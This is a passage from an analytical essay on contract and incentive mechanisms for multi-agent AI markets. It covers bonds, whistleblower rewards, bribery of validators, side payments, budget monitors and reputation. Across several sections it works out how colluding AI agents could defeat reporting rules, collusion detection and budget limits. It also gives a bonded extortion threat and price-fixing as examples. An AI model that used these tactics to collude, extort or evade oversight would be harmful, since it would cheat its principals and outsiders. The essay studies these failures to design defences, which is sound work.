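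Even this minimum can be too low, because it leaves out shirking. Liu and colleagues first define the payoff from collusion to include the costs a robot saves by skipping work, but they leave those savings out when they derive the general minimum. If each of the two robots also charges for 100 jobs it never does, it saves another $5,000 and makes $23,000, so the $18,000 deposit no longer makes reporting worthwhile. If they skip all their jobs, they make $36,000 each. A safe minimum would therefore use the full fee per task instead of the profit. The general minimum is generous for larger coalitions, so with three or more members it is too low only if profit is less than a third of the fee.

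### What happens when only the first report pays

Liu and colleagues claim that the game has a unique equilibrium in which collusion cannot last. Their proof assumes that every reporter gets the full reward whatever the others do, so everyone reports. But the rules pay only the first valid report. If all four robots report at once and chance decides who is first, each has a one-in-four chance of gaining $9,000 and a three-in-four chance of losing $3,000, for an average gain of zero.

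A silent member would lose $3,000 for certain, so reporting is still better than silence and the coalition still collapses. But there may be more than one equilibrium. If one robot is always the fastest, the others lose their deposits whether or not they report, so either choice is consistent with equilibrium. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) suggests a rule modelled on leniency for cartel members, in which the first to report gets immunity and later reporters get progressively less leniency. Slower members would then still have a reason to report.

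The proof also doesn't cover the case where the accused robots change their minds. If they expect a report, they can behave honestly, and the reporter loses its second deposit. So there is another equilibrium in which everyone abandons the plan and nobody reports. That outcome is harmless, but it means a member should report only if it is fairly sure its partners will go ahead. It can't wait to be certain, because a report made after the damage has begun earns nothing. Liu and colleagues reply that robots that back out would forfeit money they had pledged to the coalition, and that this would compensate the reporter. That works only if the coalition took such pledges and its rules pay the reporter.

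False reports are another weakness. A robot that accuses three honest ones gains 3*D* if the manager believes it and loses *D* otherwise, so lying is profitable on average if the manager believes more than one false report in four. If it accuses nine, the threshold falls to one in ten. Liu and colleagues argue that a large enough deposit prevents this, but the size of *D* makes no difference because the reward and the penalty both grow in proportion to it. A more accurate manager would help, as would a reporting deposit that rises with the number of robots accused.

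### Collusion deposits

The coalition can respond with a bond of its own. Suppose the four robots each put a $10,000 "collusion deposit" into a smart contract, which returns the money after the job but keeps the deposit of any member that reports. A robot that reports now gains $9,000 from the manager but loses $10,000 to the coalition.

A much smaller collusion deposit would be enough if *D* were exactly $3,000, because colluding and reporting would then pay the same and any penalty for reporting would make colluding the better choice. Liu and colleagues use the higher threshold of (*n* − 1)*D*, or $9,000 here, because the coalition can then also repay the three betrayed members for their lost honesty deposits. The manager could raise *D* to $5,000, which would increase the reward to $15,000. But a collusion deposit above $6,000 would make colluding the better choice again, and one above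 $15,000 would cancel out the whole reward. The colluders can choose their deposit after seeing the manager's, and they get it back if nobody reports.

An earlier model, from *Betrayal, Distrust, and Rationality* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2017), seems to offer a solution. A client gives the same calculation to two cloud companies and compares their answers. If the answers differ, a trusted third party repeats the calculation. A company that cheated loses its deposit, which pays the third party's fee, and the honest company receives the rest.

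Suppose the client pays each company $100, the calculation costs $50, the third party charges $250 and the deposit is $310. Two honest companies make $50 each. If they submit the same wrong answer without doing the work, they make $100 each. But if only one cheats, the honest company makes $110, so each has a reason to betray the other.

The companies can remove that reason with a contract of their own. The ringleader pays its partner a $20 bribe, and each company posts a $410 collusion deposit that it loses if it submits anything other than the agreed wrong answer. The deposits make betrayal too expensive, so the ringleader makes $80 and its partner makes $120.

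The client responds by offering immunity and a reward to the first company that reports the plot. The partner submits the agreed wrong answer, which protects its collusion deposit, and privately gives the client the right one. The partner ends up with $130, while the ringleader loses $330. Dong and colleagues prove that neither company starts a plot, since any ringleader can foresee this outcome, and that both do the work honestly.

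The countermove works because the colluders' contract depends only on the answers submitted. Dong and colleagues' proof doesn't cover a contract in which the colluders instead agree to destroy both deposits if the client calls in the third party when their answers match. The paper assumes that a client won't pay for a second calculation without good reason, so such a call would mean that one of the colluders had reported the other. Reporting would then bring in $130 and cost $410, so colluding would be profitable again.

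### Does anonymity protect the reporter?

Liu and colleagues counter collusion deposits by hiding the reporter's identity. The reporter uses a ring signature, which proves that some member of a group signed a message without revealing which one, and receives its reward at an address it uses only once. The coalition then doesn't know whose deposit to take. In their simulations, collusion rose without anonymity.

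The protection is weaker against partners than against strangers. In a system of ten robots, a stranger has a one-in-ten chance of guessing who reported. But if only the four colluders knew of the plan, each of the three betrayed members can rule out itself and the robots outside the coalition, which leaves three suspects. In a coalition of two, the betrayed member knows at once who reported. It might struggle to prove this to a smart contract, since each robot could accuse the other, but it can refuse to work with its partner again without proof.

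A coalition can also deter reports without identifying the reporter. If any report destroys every member's collusion deposit, the reporter loses $10,000 to gain $9,000. The contract can detect a report because the forfeited honesty deposits are on a blockchain. The money has to leave the coalition, since dividing it equally among the members would give the reporter its deposit back. Liu and colleagues' proof covers only punishments aimed at the reporter, so it doesn't rule this out.

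Under collective forfeiture, the colluders also lose everything if the manager discovers the plan without a report. Suppose that each would then lose its $3,000 honesty deposit and its $10,000 collusion deposit and earn nothing. Colluding would still be more profitable than honest work if the chance of discovery was below about 27%. The scheme therefore needs detection to deter this kind of coalition, although Liu and colleagues present it as an alternative to costly detection.

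The manager's other options are weak. It could keep a report secret until the collusion deposits have been returned, but the coalition could lock them up for longer. It could promise to refund whatever an agent loses by reporting, but agents could then fake a plot and arrange to forfeit their deposits to a friend.

Reporting also fails if one operator secretly owns all the members, since a report would only move money between its accounts. Liu and colleagues assume that every robot is an independent party. In an open market, somebody would have to check for Sybil identities before relying on the threat of betrayal.

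### Bribing the judges

A coalition that cannot hide a breach might still bribe those who judge it. *STAKESURE* (Deb, Raynor and Kannan, 2024) studies the same problem among validators, who post stakes and vote on which transactions a blockchain accepts. In its model, an attacker needs validators with a third of the total stake to approve two conflicting versions of the record. The attacker offers each validator a bribe of *B*₁ if the attack fails and *B*₂ if it succeeds.

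a16z crypto's *The cryptoeconomics of slashing*, an article by members of the same team, sets out what a validator with stake *S* and normal reward *R* ends up with.

| Validator's choice | Attack fails | Attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **Without forfeiture:** refuses the bribe | *S* + *R* | 0 |
| **Without forfeiture:** accepts | *S* + *B*₁ | *B*₂ |
| **With forfeiture:** refuses the bribe | *S* + *R* | *S* |
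| **With forfeiture:** accepts | *B*₁ | *B*₂ |

In the case without forfeiture, the model assumes that a successful attack makes the blockchain's currency worthless, so honest validators lose their stakes along with everyone else. The attacker can offer validators slightly more than *R* if the attack fails and almost nothing if it succeeds. Accepting is better for each validator in both cases, so they all accept, the attack succeeds, and the attacker never has to pay the larger bribe.

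With forfeiture, only validators who accept a bribe lose their stakes, so each bribe must exceed *S* even if the attack succeeds. Bribing a third of the validators therefore costs at least a third of all the money staked. With 900 validators staking $32,000 each, that is at least $9.6 million.

This protection depends on evidence from outside the vote. A validator that approves two conflicting records leaves two signatures that anyone can check. But as a16z crypto notes, software cannot prove that a validator is deliberately ignoring certain transactions. Negligence by an AI agent is similarly hard to prove. If a majority of adjudicators decides the question, a bribed majority keeps its own bonds and may be able to take those of the honest minority, so bribes could be cheap again. Auditors in TRUST face this risk because they can lose money for voting against the consensus.

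AgentCity's stakes for human adjudicators leave a smaller gap. Each of seven adjudicators stakes a seventh of the mission's value, or $14,286 for a $100,000 mission. Five votes decide a case, so even if bribed adjudicators always lost their stakes, a coalition could buy a verdict for about $71,400 and take $100,000. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that the protection stops at 71% of the mission's value and recommend tripling the stakes in real use, which would close the gap if bribes are detected.

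Reducing the gain from an attack can be cheaper than raising the bonds. In June 2023, by Deb and colleagues' figures, validators had staked $33 billion on Ethereum to protect assets worth about $410 billion. A third of the stake was only $11 billion, but an attacker with that much stake could not just take the assets, because honest validators would reject invalid transfers. The main danger was in trades with a step outside the blockchain. For example, an attacker could sell coins to an exchange for cash, then reverse the transfer of the coins. Deb and colleagues therefore propose that exchanges delay payment until any conflicting record would have appeared. A market for AI agents could delay irreversible actions for the same reason.

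### When the operator of the device cheats

Validators can also profit without taking bribes. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, draw lessons for AI from blockchain trading, where the party that decides the order of transactions sees them before they take effect. If it sees a large purchase coming, it can buy first and then sell at the higher price the purchase causes. An agent that reveals its plans so that others will trust its commitment gives whoever runs the commitment device the same advantage.

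They illustrate the problem with two drivers at a junction who follow a random signal. Obeying it earns each driver an average of 4.33 points, but a driver who always goes first earns 7. A driver would therefore gain by offering a bribe of less than 2.67 points per crossing to always go first. The other driver couldn't tell a single rigged signal from a fair one, though a long run of them would look suspicious.

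A contract can be one-sided even if everyone runs it honestly. Sun and colleagues point to learning agents that came to propose contracts giving themselves nearly all the benefit of cooperation. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, cooperation raises the total payoff from 2 to 4. An agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could claim 2.99 and leave its partner 1.01, barely more than the partner would get without a deal.

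Sun and colleagues also warn that penalties work poorly when a breach is occasionally extremely profitable. They cite a $20 million loss in 2023, when an attacker exploited a commitment in Ethereum's trading system that was far more profitable to break than to keep. A bond set to cover the typical gain would not have stopped the attack.

### Threats and races to commit

A bond makes any promise more credible, including a promise to do harm. Suppose an agent threatens to publish a company's private data unless the company pays $5,000. Publishing would cost the agent $1,000 and gain it nothing, so the company might not believe the threat. The agent could then post a $10,000 bond that it loses if the company refuses to pay and the agent doesn't publish. Publishing would now cost the agent less than backing down, and a company that would lose $50,000 from a leak has a strong reason to pay.

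The company could protect itself by committing first, with a bond it would lose if it ever paid a ransom. An extortionist that knew of this bond would have little to gain from a threat. But if each side commits without knowing about the other's commitment, the company refuses to pay, the agent publishes, and both are worse off.

The drivers at the junction face a similar danger if there is no signal. If one goes and the other stops, the one who goes gets 7 and the other gets 2. If both stop, they get 4 each, and if both go, they crash and get 0. A driver who visibly commits to going gets 7, because the other's best reply is to stop. Each therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, even before learning what the other has done, and if both do so, they crash. Software agents could make such commitments faster than a person could step in.

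A marketplace can refuse to enforce threats and collusion deposits, but a coalition can run its contract on another blockchain. The cost is unlikely to stop the coalition. Dong and colleagues ran their anti-collusion contracts on the public Ethereum network for less than $1 each, and a contract between colluders need not be more complicated.

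## Theory: contracts that limit actions or pay by outcome

Agents can also bind one another with a contract that moves money between them according to what each one does. Suppose the two agents in the earlier prisoner's dilemma sign a contract under which an agent that defects pays the other 1.5 points. The payoffs become:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 2 | 1.5, 1.5 |
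| **Row defects** | 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 1.5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperating is half a point better in both cases, and if both agents cooperate, neither pays the fine. Any fine above 1 would work, because without a fine an agent gains 1 by defecting. As with a bond, the fine has to be larger if some defections go unproven.

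The fine of 1.5 is an example from *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022), which Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues published as a journal article in 2024. The paper's main result covers much longer interactions.

### A guarantee for longer games

In a Markov game, agents act repeatedly, and their combined actions determine their rewards and the situation they face next. Haupt and colleagues add a stage before play starts, in which one agent proposes a contract that sets transfers of reward between agents for every situation and combination of actions. The contract binds everyone if all the other agents accept it. Otherwise, they play without it.

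The theorem is that every subgame-perfect equilibrium of this larger game gives the agents the highest total reward they could achieve. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it remains an equilibrium from any point the game might reach, which rules out threats that an agent would not carry out. The theorem requires that every agent can observe the whole state of the game and that the possible contracts include the transfers used in the proof. The model also assumes perfect enforcement.

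With two agents, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Take the plan with the highest total reward, and write a contract that fines any agent for departing from it by more than the agent could ever gain. No departure goes unnoticed, so both agents follow the plan.
2. Add a transfer that leaves the responder no worse off than if it had refused. The responder accepts, and the proposer keeps everything else.
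3. Suppose some equilibrium had a lower total reward. The proposer could switch to the contract from step 2 and keep the difference, so this was not an equilibrium after all.

The same argument explains why the result is lopsided. The responder gets only what it would have had without a deal, so an agent in the earlier example could claim 2.99 of the 4 points. The guarantee can also fail if several agents make proposals.

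Full observation is the harder condition to meet in practice. In the ledger example, the third agent saw a table of figures but nobody saw where they came from, so a fine for using stolen data would rarely have applied. A contract can sometimes get around this by fining something visible, such as handing over a figure without a source, whether or not the figure was stolen.

### Agents can still refuse to sign

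In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prove a weaker result for one-off games. They extend a game by letting the players propose, vote on and accept contracts. If every player would prefer a given combination of actions to an equilibrium of the original game, the extended game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium with exactly that combination's payoffs (Theorem 1).

Under the contract in the proof, each player that does its part collects from every other player a sum larger than anything it could gain by doing something else. When everyone does their part, these payments cancel out, so the players get the payoffs they wanted.

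But the theorem guarantees only that a good equilibrium exists. Tewolde and colleagues point out that in another equilibrium, everyone rejects the contract and defects. The contract needs everyone's consent, so an agent that expects another to refuse gains nothing by accepting. This cannot happen in the two-agent version of the game with a single proposer, because the responder alone decides whether the contract takes effect. A marketplace that wants agents to reach agreements may therefore do better to have one party make an offer and the other accept or reject it than to hold a vote, though the proposer would take most of the gain. In the *CoopEval* experiments, the language models usually did accept the winning contract.

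### Promises that one side makes alone

An agent can also promise a payment without anyone's consent. If each agent in the prisoner's dilemma promises the other 1.5 points for cooperating, the payoffs are the same as in the table above. The economists Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed in 2005 that such promises can still fail, because each agent picks the promise that suits it best.

Suppose that defecting against a cooperator earns 3.5 points instead of 3. Row can now do better than mutual cooperation by planning to defect and promising Column slightly more than 1 point for cooperating anyway. Column accepts, since without the promise it would get 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Row also promises Column a ruinous payment if Row ever cooperates, which commits Row to defecting even if Column has offered it money to cooperate. Row ends up with almost 2.5 points and Column with just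 over 1. Either agent can secure almost 2.5 in this way, whatever the other has promised. Mutual cooperation gives them only 4 points to share, so at least one of them would get less than that and would do better by abandoning it.

With the original payoff of 3, the same manoeuvre earns just under 2, so cooperation can survive if each agent promises exactly 1 point. Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie as showing that one-sided promises cannot produce cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. That claim is too strong for these payoffs, which their benchmark also uses. It becomes true if the temptation to defect is slightly greater.

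*Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example in which a promise destroys a good outcome. Two drivers approach each other, and each can swerve or go straight.

| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First driver swerves** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| **First driver goes straight** | 2, 0 | −10, −10 |

The drivers' combined payoff is highest if the first swerves and the second goes straight, and neither would then want to change its choice. But the first driver can promise to pay the second 20 points if this happens. This would reduce its own payoff in that outcome to −19, which is worse than the −10 from a crash, so it will now go straight whatever the other does. The second driver then has to swerve to avoid a crash. The first driver never pays the 20 points and gets 2 instead of 1, but the total falls from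 3 to 2.

This threat takes the form of a gift, so a marketplace that refused to enforce bonds that back threats, but enforced any generous promise, would enforce it.

How much agents lose from this depends on the details of the contracting process. *Two-player preplay negotiation games with conditional offers* (2013) notes that a more general contracting game, by Ellingsen and Paltseva, always has efficient equilibria. But when one agent has information that another needs, promises of payment may not help at all. *Sender-Receiver Games with Payment Commitments* (2026) studies a sender that will learn the state of the world and a receiver that must act on the sender's message. Either can promise payments that depend on the receiver's action and on the state, which both can verify afterwards. In one of the paper's games, the players do no better than if the messages were meaningless, even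 though better outcomes exist, whether they make their promises at the same time or the sender goes first.

### Making promises in small steps

One remedy is to let the agents vote, once their promises are public, on whether to keep them all or cancel them all. A single vote to cancel voids every promise. Geffner and colleagues show that the agents can then reach any outcome that has the highest total payoff and leaves everyone better off than some equilibrium of the original game. The researchers consider this remedy mostly unrealistic because it lets one agent cancel another's binding contract.

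They propose small steps instead. In each round, every agent may add promises up to a fixed cap, and all promises so far are public and binding. Another round follows only if everyone agrees. Otherwise, they play the game with whatever promises they have already made. Here is their example, with the first agent choosing the row:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | −2, −2 |
| **B** | −2, −2 | 10, −3 |

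Without payments, the second agent always prefers A, so they both choose A and get nothing. Suppose the cap is 1 point per round. The first agent promises the second 1 point if they both choose B, and promises another point in each of the next five rounds. The payoffs from both choosing B change from 10 and −3 to 4 and 3, and both agents then choose B.

If either agent does anything else along the way, the other stops the process and they both choose A. An agent can't escape this punishment with a surprise promise, because whoever moves away from A alone loses 2 points and nobody can promise more than 1 at a time. A cap of 1 would also have ruled out the promise of 20 in the game with the two drivers.

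Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game, except in some degenerate cases. As with *CoopEval*, the result only guarantees that a good equilibrium exists, so agents might still settle on a worse one. But they can't end up much worse off than they started, since any agent can stop after the first round. The agents also must agree how to divide the gain, and the paper suggests a default such as an equal split.

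The small steps would be slow for people, but software agents could get through thousands of rounds in a few seconds. The cap also has to cover every promise an agent makes, which is harder to achieve. An agent that could post a large bond on another blockchain during the rounds would be back in the position of the first driver.

### Paying a team for its joint result

The contracts so far depend on what each agent did, but often a buyer can observe only what the group produced. Suppose three agents write a report, a broker sells it, and the agents share the money equally. Taking care costs an agent 4 points and adds 9 to the price. If all three take care, the report sells for 27 and each agent makes 9 − 4 = 5. If one agent shirks, the report sells for 18 and each agent's share is 6. The shirker keeps all 6, while the other two make 2 each. Care adds only 3 to an agent's own share and costs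 it 4, so each agent is better off shirking whatever the others do, even though they all make nothing if all three shirk.

The economist Bengt Holmström showed in 1982 that a team can't solve this problem just by dividing the money differently. In this example, deterring shirking requires an agent's pay to be at least 4 points lower when the report sells for 18 than when it sells for 27. Nobody can tell from the price who shirked, so all three agents must face this drop at once. Their total pay must fall by at least 12, from 27 to no more than 15. But the report still brings in 18 points, so at least 3 have to leave the team.

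A contract that pays only if everyone takes care meets this requirement. Each agent gets 9 if the report sells for 27 and nothing otherwise, so a lone shirker makes 0 instead of 5. This applies joint liability to pay, as the fund did when it withheld $2,400 in the ledger example. But everyone shirking is still an equilibrium, because an agent that expects another to shirk would spend 4 points on care and get no pay.

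The other difficulty is deciding who gets the 18 points. If the broker keeps them, it profits from failure. It could secretly pay one agent 6 points to shirk, which is more than the 5 that agent would have earned, and keep the remaining 12. The two careful agents would lose 4 points each. A smaller forfeiture doesn't help. Suppose each agent still gets 4 points when the report sells for 18. The broker then keeps only 6, but an agent now loses only 1 point by shirking, so a smaller bribe is enough. With any equal payment low enough to deter shirking, the broker gains at least 3 points more than the shirker loses, so a bribe can always leave both of them better off.

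Destroying the forfeited money removes the broker's motive. But once a report has sold for 18, everyone would rather share the money than destroy it, and agents that expect to renegotiate have no reason to take care. A smart contract that nobody can amend would make the threat to destroy the money credible, which is an advantage over an ordinary contract. The money could instead go to a party with no influence over the work, if the team can find one.

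If the broker could see who took care, it could pay each careful agent 9 points and the others nothing. A reliable log of what each agent did may therefore be more useful than a clever way of dividing the points.

### How much of their rewards agents must share

Agents can also agree in advance to give one another a share of their earnings, without specifying any actions. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023) look for the smallest share that makes cooperation each agent's best choice whatever the others do. A smaller required share means the dilemma is easier to solve.

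Suppose each agent in a prisoner's dilemma gives the other a share *x* of its reward. If the other cooperates, an agent gets 2 by cooperating and 3(1 − *x*) by defecting. If the other defects, an agent gets 3*x* by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases when *x* is above one third, so the agents can keep almost two thirds of what they earn.

With more agents, the share each must give away can depend on who shares with whom. Suppose ten agents form a ring, and each can give up 1 point so that the next agent gets 2. If every agent has to divide what it gives away equally among the other nine, only a ninth of it reaches the agent that helped it, and each must give away about 82% of its reward. If each agent shares only with the one that helps it, a third is again enough. Willis and colleagues likewise find that in some games the required share doesn't grow with the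 number of agents, while in others agents may have to give away almost everything. They provide an algorithm that finds the smallest transfers needed for any number of agents.

Reward sharing even seems to solve the team problem. If each of the three agents gives away slightly more than a quarter of its net reward, split equally between its partners, an agent no longer gains by shirking. At exactly a quarter, a lone shirker makes 6 points, keeps 4.5 and receives 0.5 from its partners, for a total of 5, the same as if it had taken care. This is consistent with Holmström's result because these agents share their costs as well as their income. They must therefore be able to verify one another's costs, but a partner could invent some. A bill for computing time is easy to check, but it doesn't prove that the agent spent the time checking its work.

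### Fines and blocks

A fine leaves the decision to the agent. Suppose the fund in the ledger example charges $500 for each visit to a website that isn't on its list. One unlisted site has a public filing that would make the report $800 more valuable to the agent's operator. The agent visits it and pays the fine, and no one objects. Another unlisted site has the stolen ledger, which is worth $2,000 to the operator, so the agent visits that too. The fine would lead to the right decision in both cases only if it equalled the harm that each visit caused. A gateway that blocks unlisted sites keeps the agent from the stolen ledger, but also from the filing.

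Fines therefore suit actions whose harm somebody can estimate and repair. Blocks are better where the harm is very large or nobody knows how large it is, as with the irreversible actions discussed earlier. Many contracts would block a few actions and set fines for the rest.

Limits on individual agents may not limit what they can do together. For example, an agent that can read customer records but not send email could pass the records to an agent that can send email but can't read them directly. The data could then leak even though each agent kept to its limits. The contract also has to cover what agents pass to each other.

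Agents can also limit their own actions. In disarmament games, which Yuan Deng and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2017, players take turns permanently giving up some of their options. In the prisoner's dilemma, whoever goes first would be making a mistake to give up defection all at once, since the other agent could then defect and get 3. But an agent can give it up gradually. Suppose one agent, Row, commits to defecting at most 90% of the time, and the other, Column, does the same. Each now expects 1.1 points instead of 1. If Column doesn't follow, Row has lost only 0.1 and can stop there.

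Each step of disarmament is worth taking only because the other agent may respond with another. If both know which step is the last, the agent due to take it has no reason to, so the agent before it has no reason to act either, and so on back to the first step. Somebody must also verify that an agent keeps to its limit, such as defecting no more than 90% of the time, which is difficult to do from a single action. According to Willis and colleagues, disarmament can't resolve every social dilemma.

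*CoopEval* includes a simpler arrangement, in which agents can hand their decision to a mediator that follows a published rule. The mediator cooperates on behalf of both agents if both delegate, and defects on behalf of an agent that delegates alone. If Column delegates, Row gets 2 by also delegating and at most 1 by acting for itself. The arrangement needs no money, so it would work for agents with nothing to forfeit, but both agents have to trust the mediator to decide for them.

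### Limits on delegated budgets

Money and computing time are the easiest things to limit, because software can count them. *Agent Contracts* (Ye and Tan, 2026) describes a research system in which two agents kept asking each other for clarification for 11 days. The operators noticed when they got a $47,000 bill. The paper proposes a contract that lists an agent's inputs, required outputs, permitted tools, resource limits, time limit, success criteria and conditions for stopping. An external monitor tracks the agent's resource use and stops the agent when it exceeds a limit.

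The monitor doesn't punish the agent. Ye and Tan argue that penalties make little sense for an agent that exists for only one task. They instead hold the orchestrator, the agent that divided up the work, responsible for how it allocated the budget.

An agent may hire others under contracts, but the budgets it hands out can't add up to more than its own. For example, an agent with 100,000 tokens (the units of text that a language model processes) could give three helpers 30,000 each and keep 10,000. The same rule applies if the helpers hire agents, so all the agents together stay within the original budget. The rule limits combined spending only when the budgets come from the same source. If three separate operators each limit their agents to $5,000, a coalition of those agents can still spend $15,000.

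Ye and Tan tested the limits on 70 programming problems, with one agent writing code and another reviewing it. The contract limited the pair to 50,000 tokens and three rounds, compared with unlimited tokens and up to six rounds without it. Contracts cut average token use from 34,606 to 3,461. Much of this reduction probably came from preventing a few runaway cases, because token use without contracts varied enormously. The share of problems solved fell from 60.0% to 52.9%. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with only 70 problems, that is weak evidence that the limits are harmless.

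In 50 runs with a team of three research agents, the allocated budgets never exceeded the total, as expected when software enforces the rule. But one agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor stopped it. The monitor can count the tokens used by a call to a language model only after the call ends, so it can prevent the next call but not the current one. A contract that must never exceed its limit therefore has to reserve enough tokens for the largest call an agent could make.

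A budget can also fail because messages get lost. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation*, give an example with a budget of two payments, one each for agents A and B:

1. B makes its payment.
2. A sends its payment request, but the reply is lost.
3. The controller assumes that A has failed and returns its unspent payment to the budget.
4. B receives the returned payment and spends it.
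5. A's original request goes through after all.

The agents have made three payments from a budget that covered only two, although every allocation looked correct at the time. No agent misbehaved, but a coalition could cause the same failure deliberately by delaying replies.

Zhu and Wang's system treats an agent's payment as spent until there is reliable proof that it didn't happen. Waiting longer never counts as proof. The system stayed within its budget in tests with crashes, repeated messages and late payments, but money can remain frozen indefinitely if the proof never arrives. The guarantee of staying within budget also depends on every payment passing through a gateway that agents can't avoid. Agents that lose contact with one another can safely keep spending only from amounts set aside for each of them beforehand, because otherwise two of them might spend the same dollar.

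### What contracts leave out

Even a well-enforced contract covers only the situations its drafters thought of. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't say what should happen in every situation that might arise. Almost all contracts are incomplete, because listing every situation would take too long, nobody can foresee them all, and a court can't verify some of the facts that matter. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield, 2019) argues that the goals people give to AI systems are incomplete in the same way.

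Suppose a worker is paid to carry boxes across a room and there is a vase in the way. The contract doesn't mention the vase, but the worker walks around it. Workers know what an employer would want, and custom and the courts read many unstated terms into contracts. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes lacks this background and may walk into the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that AI systems will need to fill such gaps as people do, by drawing on the norms and institutions around them.

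The theorem for Markov games avoids the problem by assuming that contracts can set a transfer for every combination of actions in every situation. Three agents with ten possible actions each have 1,000 combinations in a single situation, and a real task has far too many situations to list. Sharing rewards requires only one agreement, which is one reason Willis and colleagues prefer it. But the rewards may leave out something important.

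Paying agents for the parts of their work that a contract measures can make the unmeasured parts worse. If the fund pays $2,400 once a checker has traced every figure to a public filing, the agents can earn the money by leaving out any figure that is hard to trace. The report would then pass the check but be of little use. The fund could add a term for completeness, but that would create new loopholes, such as padding the report with irrelevant figures.

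A contract also has to treat a ban as a separate limit, because good work can outweigh a ban that is scored as one criterion among several. In Ye and Tan's design, each success criterion has a weight, and an agent fulfils the contract if the weights of the criteria it meets add up to a set threshold. Suppose completeness counts for 80%, using only public data counts for 20%, and the threshold is 75%. An agent that finished the report with stolen data would score 80% and fulfil its contract.

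Broad terms such as "take reasonable care" cover situations that nobody foresaw, but somebody has to decide what they mean. A smart contract can't do this alone, and experiments have to test how well AI judges can. In the theory of bonds, a vague term raises the chance that an agent wrongly forfeits its bond, while a precise one leaves the agent free to do harm that the contract doesn't mention. It is therefore reasonable to use precise terms for automatic penalties and to send disputes about broad terms to a slower, more careful adjudicator.

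### Harm to people outside the contract

All the results above count only the rewards of the agents in the game. The theorem for Markov games, for example, guarantees the highest total reward only across the agents that could sign.

*CoopEval*'s version of the traveller's dilemma shows the difference. Two sellers each choose a price from $2 to $5. If they choose the same price, each earns that amount. If not, the cheaper seller earns its price plus $2, and the other earns the cheaper price minus $2. When both choose $5, each earns $5, but either could earn $6 by cutting its price to $4, so they undercut each other until both charge $2. The benchmark counts $5 as the most cooperative choice, and a contract with a large enough fine for undercutting would keep both sellers at that price. For their customers, this is price-fixing. Tewolde and colleagues warn more generally that cooperation among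 agents that disregard others can amount to collusion.

Profit-sharing would have the same effect and might look less suspicious. If each seller gives the other slightly more than a quarter of its earnings, neither gains by cutting its price from $5 to $4.

A stronger guarantee of cooperation makes things worse when the cooperation harms outsiders. Suppose outsiders lose 3 points when both agents in a prisoner's dilemma cooperate. The two agents gain 2 points in total compared with mutual defection, so everyone together is 1 point worse off. The agents might fail to reach this harmful agreement with one-sided promises, but they reach it in every equilibrium with a single proposer and a rich set of contracts.

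If the agents had to compensate the outsiders, they would each pay 1.5 points and keep 0.5. They would get 1 each without a contract, so they wouldn't sign. If the harm were only 1 point, they would each pay 0.5, keep 1.5 and sign, and the agreement would be worth having. But compensation requires someone to measure the harm and have the right to claim for it, and the people affected may be numerous or unaware of the contract.

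A client can protect some outsiders by writing their interests into its contract. In the ledger example, the retailer doesn't sign the contract, but a ban on confidential material protects it as long as the fund wants the ban enforced. If the fund would rather have the stolen figures, everyone who signed the contract is better off ignoring the ban, and only an outside authority has a reason to enforce it.

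## Theory: when reputation disciplines an agent or a group

Reputation lets customers punish a breach that no contract covers, because they can take their work elsewhere without proving anything to a judge. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) describes an agent's reputation as an asset, because damage to it limits what the agent can earn later. But someone has to keep a record of past dealings, and *Agentifying Agentic AI* (2025) observes that most systems of AI agents have no lasting memory of them.

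### A theft against future income

Suppose an agent earns 100 a month for its operator and has a chance to steal 1,500. As with bonds, treat the two as a single party. Each month of delay reduces the value of a payment by 5%, which economists call a discount factor of 0.95. Honest work from this month onwards is then worth

100 + 95 + 90.25 + … = 100/(1 − 0.95) = 2,000.

If the theft leads to a permanent ban, the agent loses 2,000 to gain 1,500, so it stays honest. But suppose it can come back under a new name and needs six months to win back its customers. It then loses only the first six terms of the sum, about 530, and the theft leaves it 970 better off. Repeating the theft every six months is worth about 5,660 today, nearly three times as much as honest work.

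A new name would have to cost the agent 28 months' income to deter the theft. An operator that plans to close its business in ten months is just as hard to deter, because it has only about 800 to lose.

Customers also have to find out about the theft. If they discover one theft in four, even a permanent ban costs the thief only 500 on average. A ban deters this theft only if customers discover more than three in four.

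### Why a better reputation can raise the temptation

The theft in this example has a fixed size, but customers trust a reputable agent with more money. *Tempting the Agent* models this with two numbers between 0 and 1. The level of a reputation is how good the agent's ratings are, and its maturity is how much evidence supports them. Together they determine how much business the agent attracts. In the paper's numerical examples, business is proportional to the square root of level × maturity, so an agent with a level of 0.81 gets five times as much business at a maturity of 1 as at 0.04.

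In each period, the agent either works honestly or steals once. If it works honestly, it earns a fee on its business and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. If it steals, it takes a share of the money it handles, then pays a restart cost and begins again with a poor reputation.

The paper's baseline has a fee of 6% and a theft of 70%. Suppose an agent can attract at most $100,000 of business a month, so that the baseline cost of restarting is $5,000. The table covers the simplest case, in which reputations change so slowly that a restarted agent stays at 1% of the maximum.

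| Discount factor | Monthly business | Value of honest work | Value of stealing and restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | $20,000 | $12,000 | $9,540 |
| 0.90 | $100,000 | $60,000 | $65,540 |
| 0.95 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $10,140 |
| 0.95 | $100,000 | $120,000 | $66,140 |

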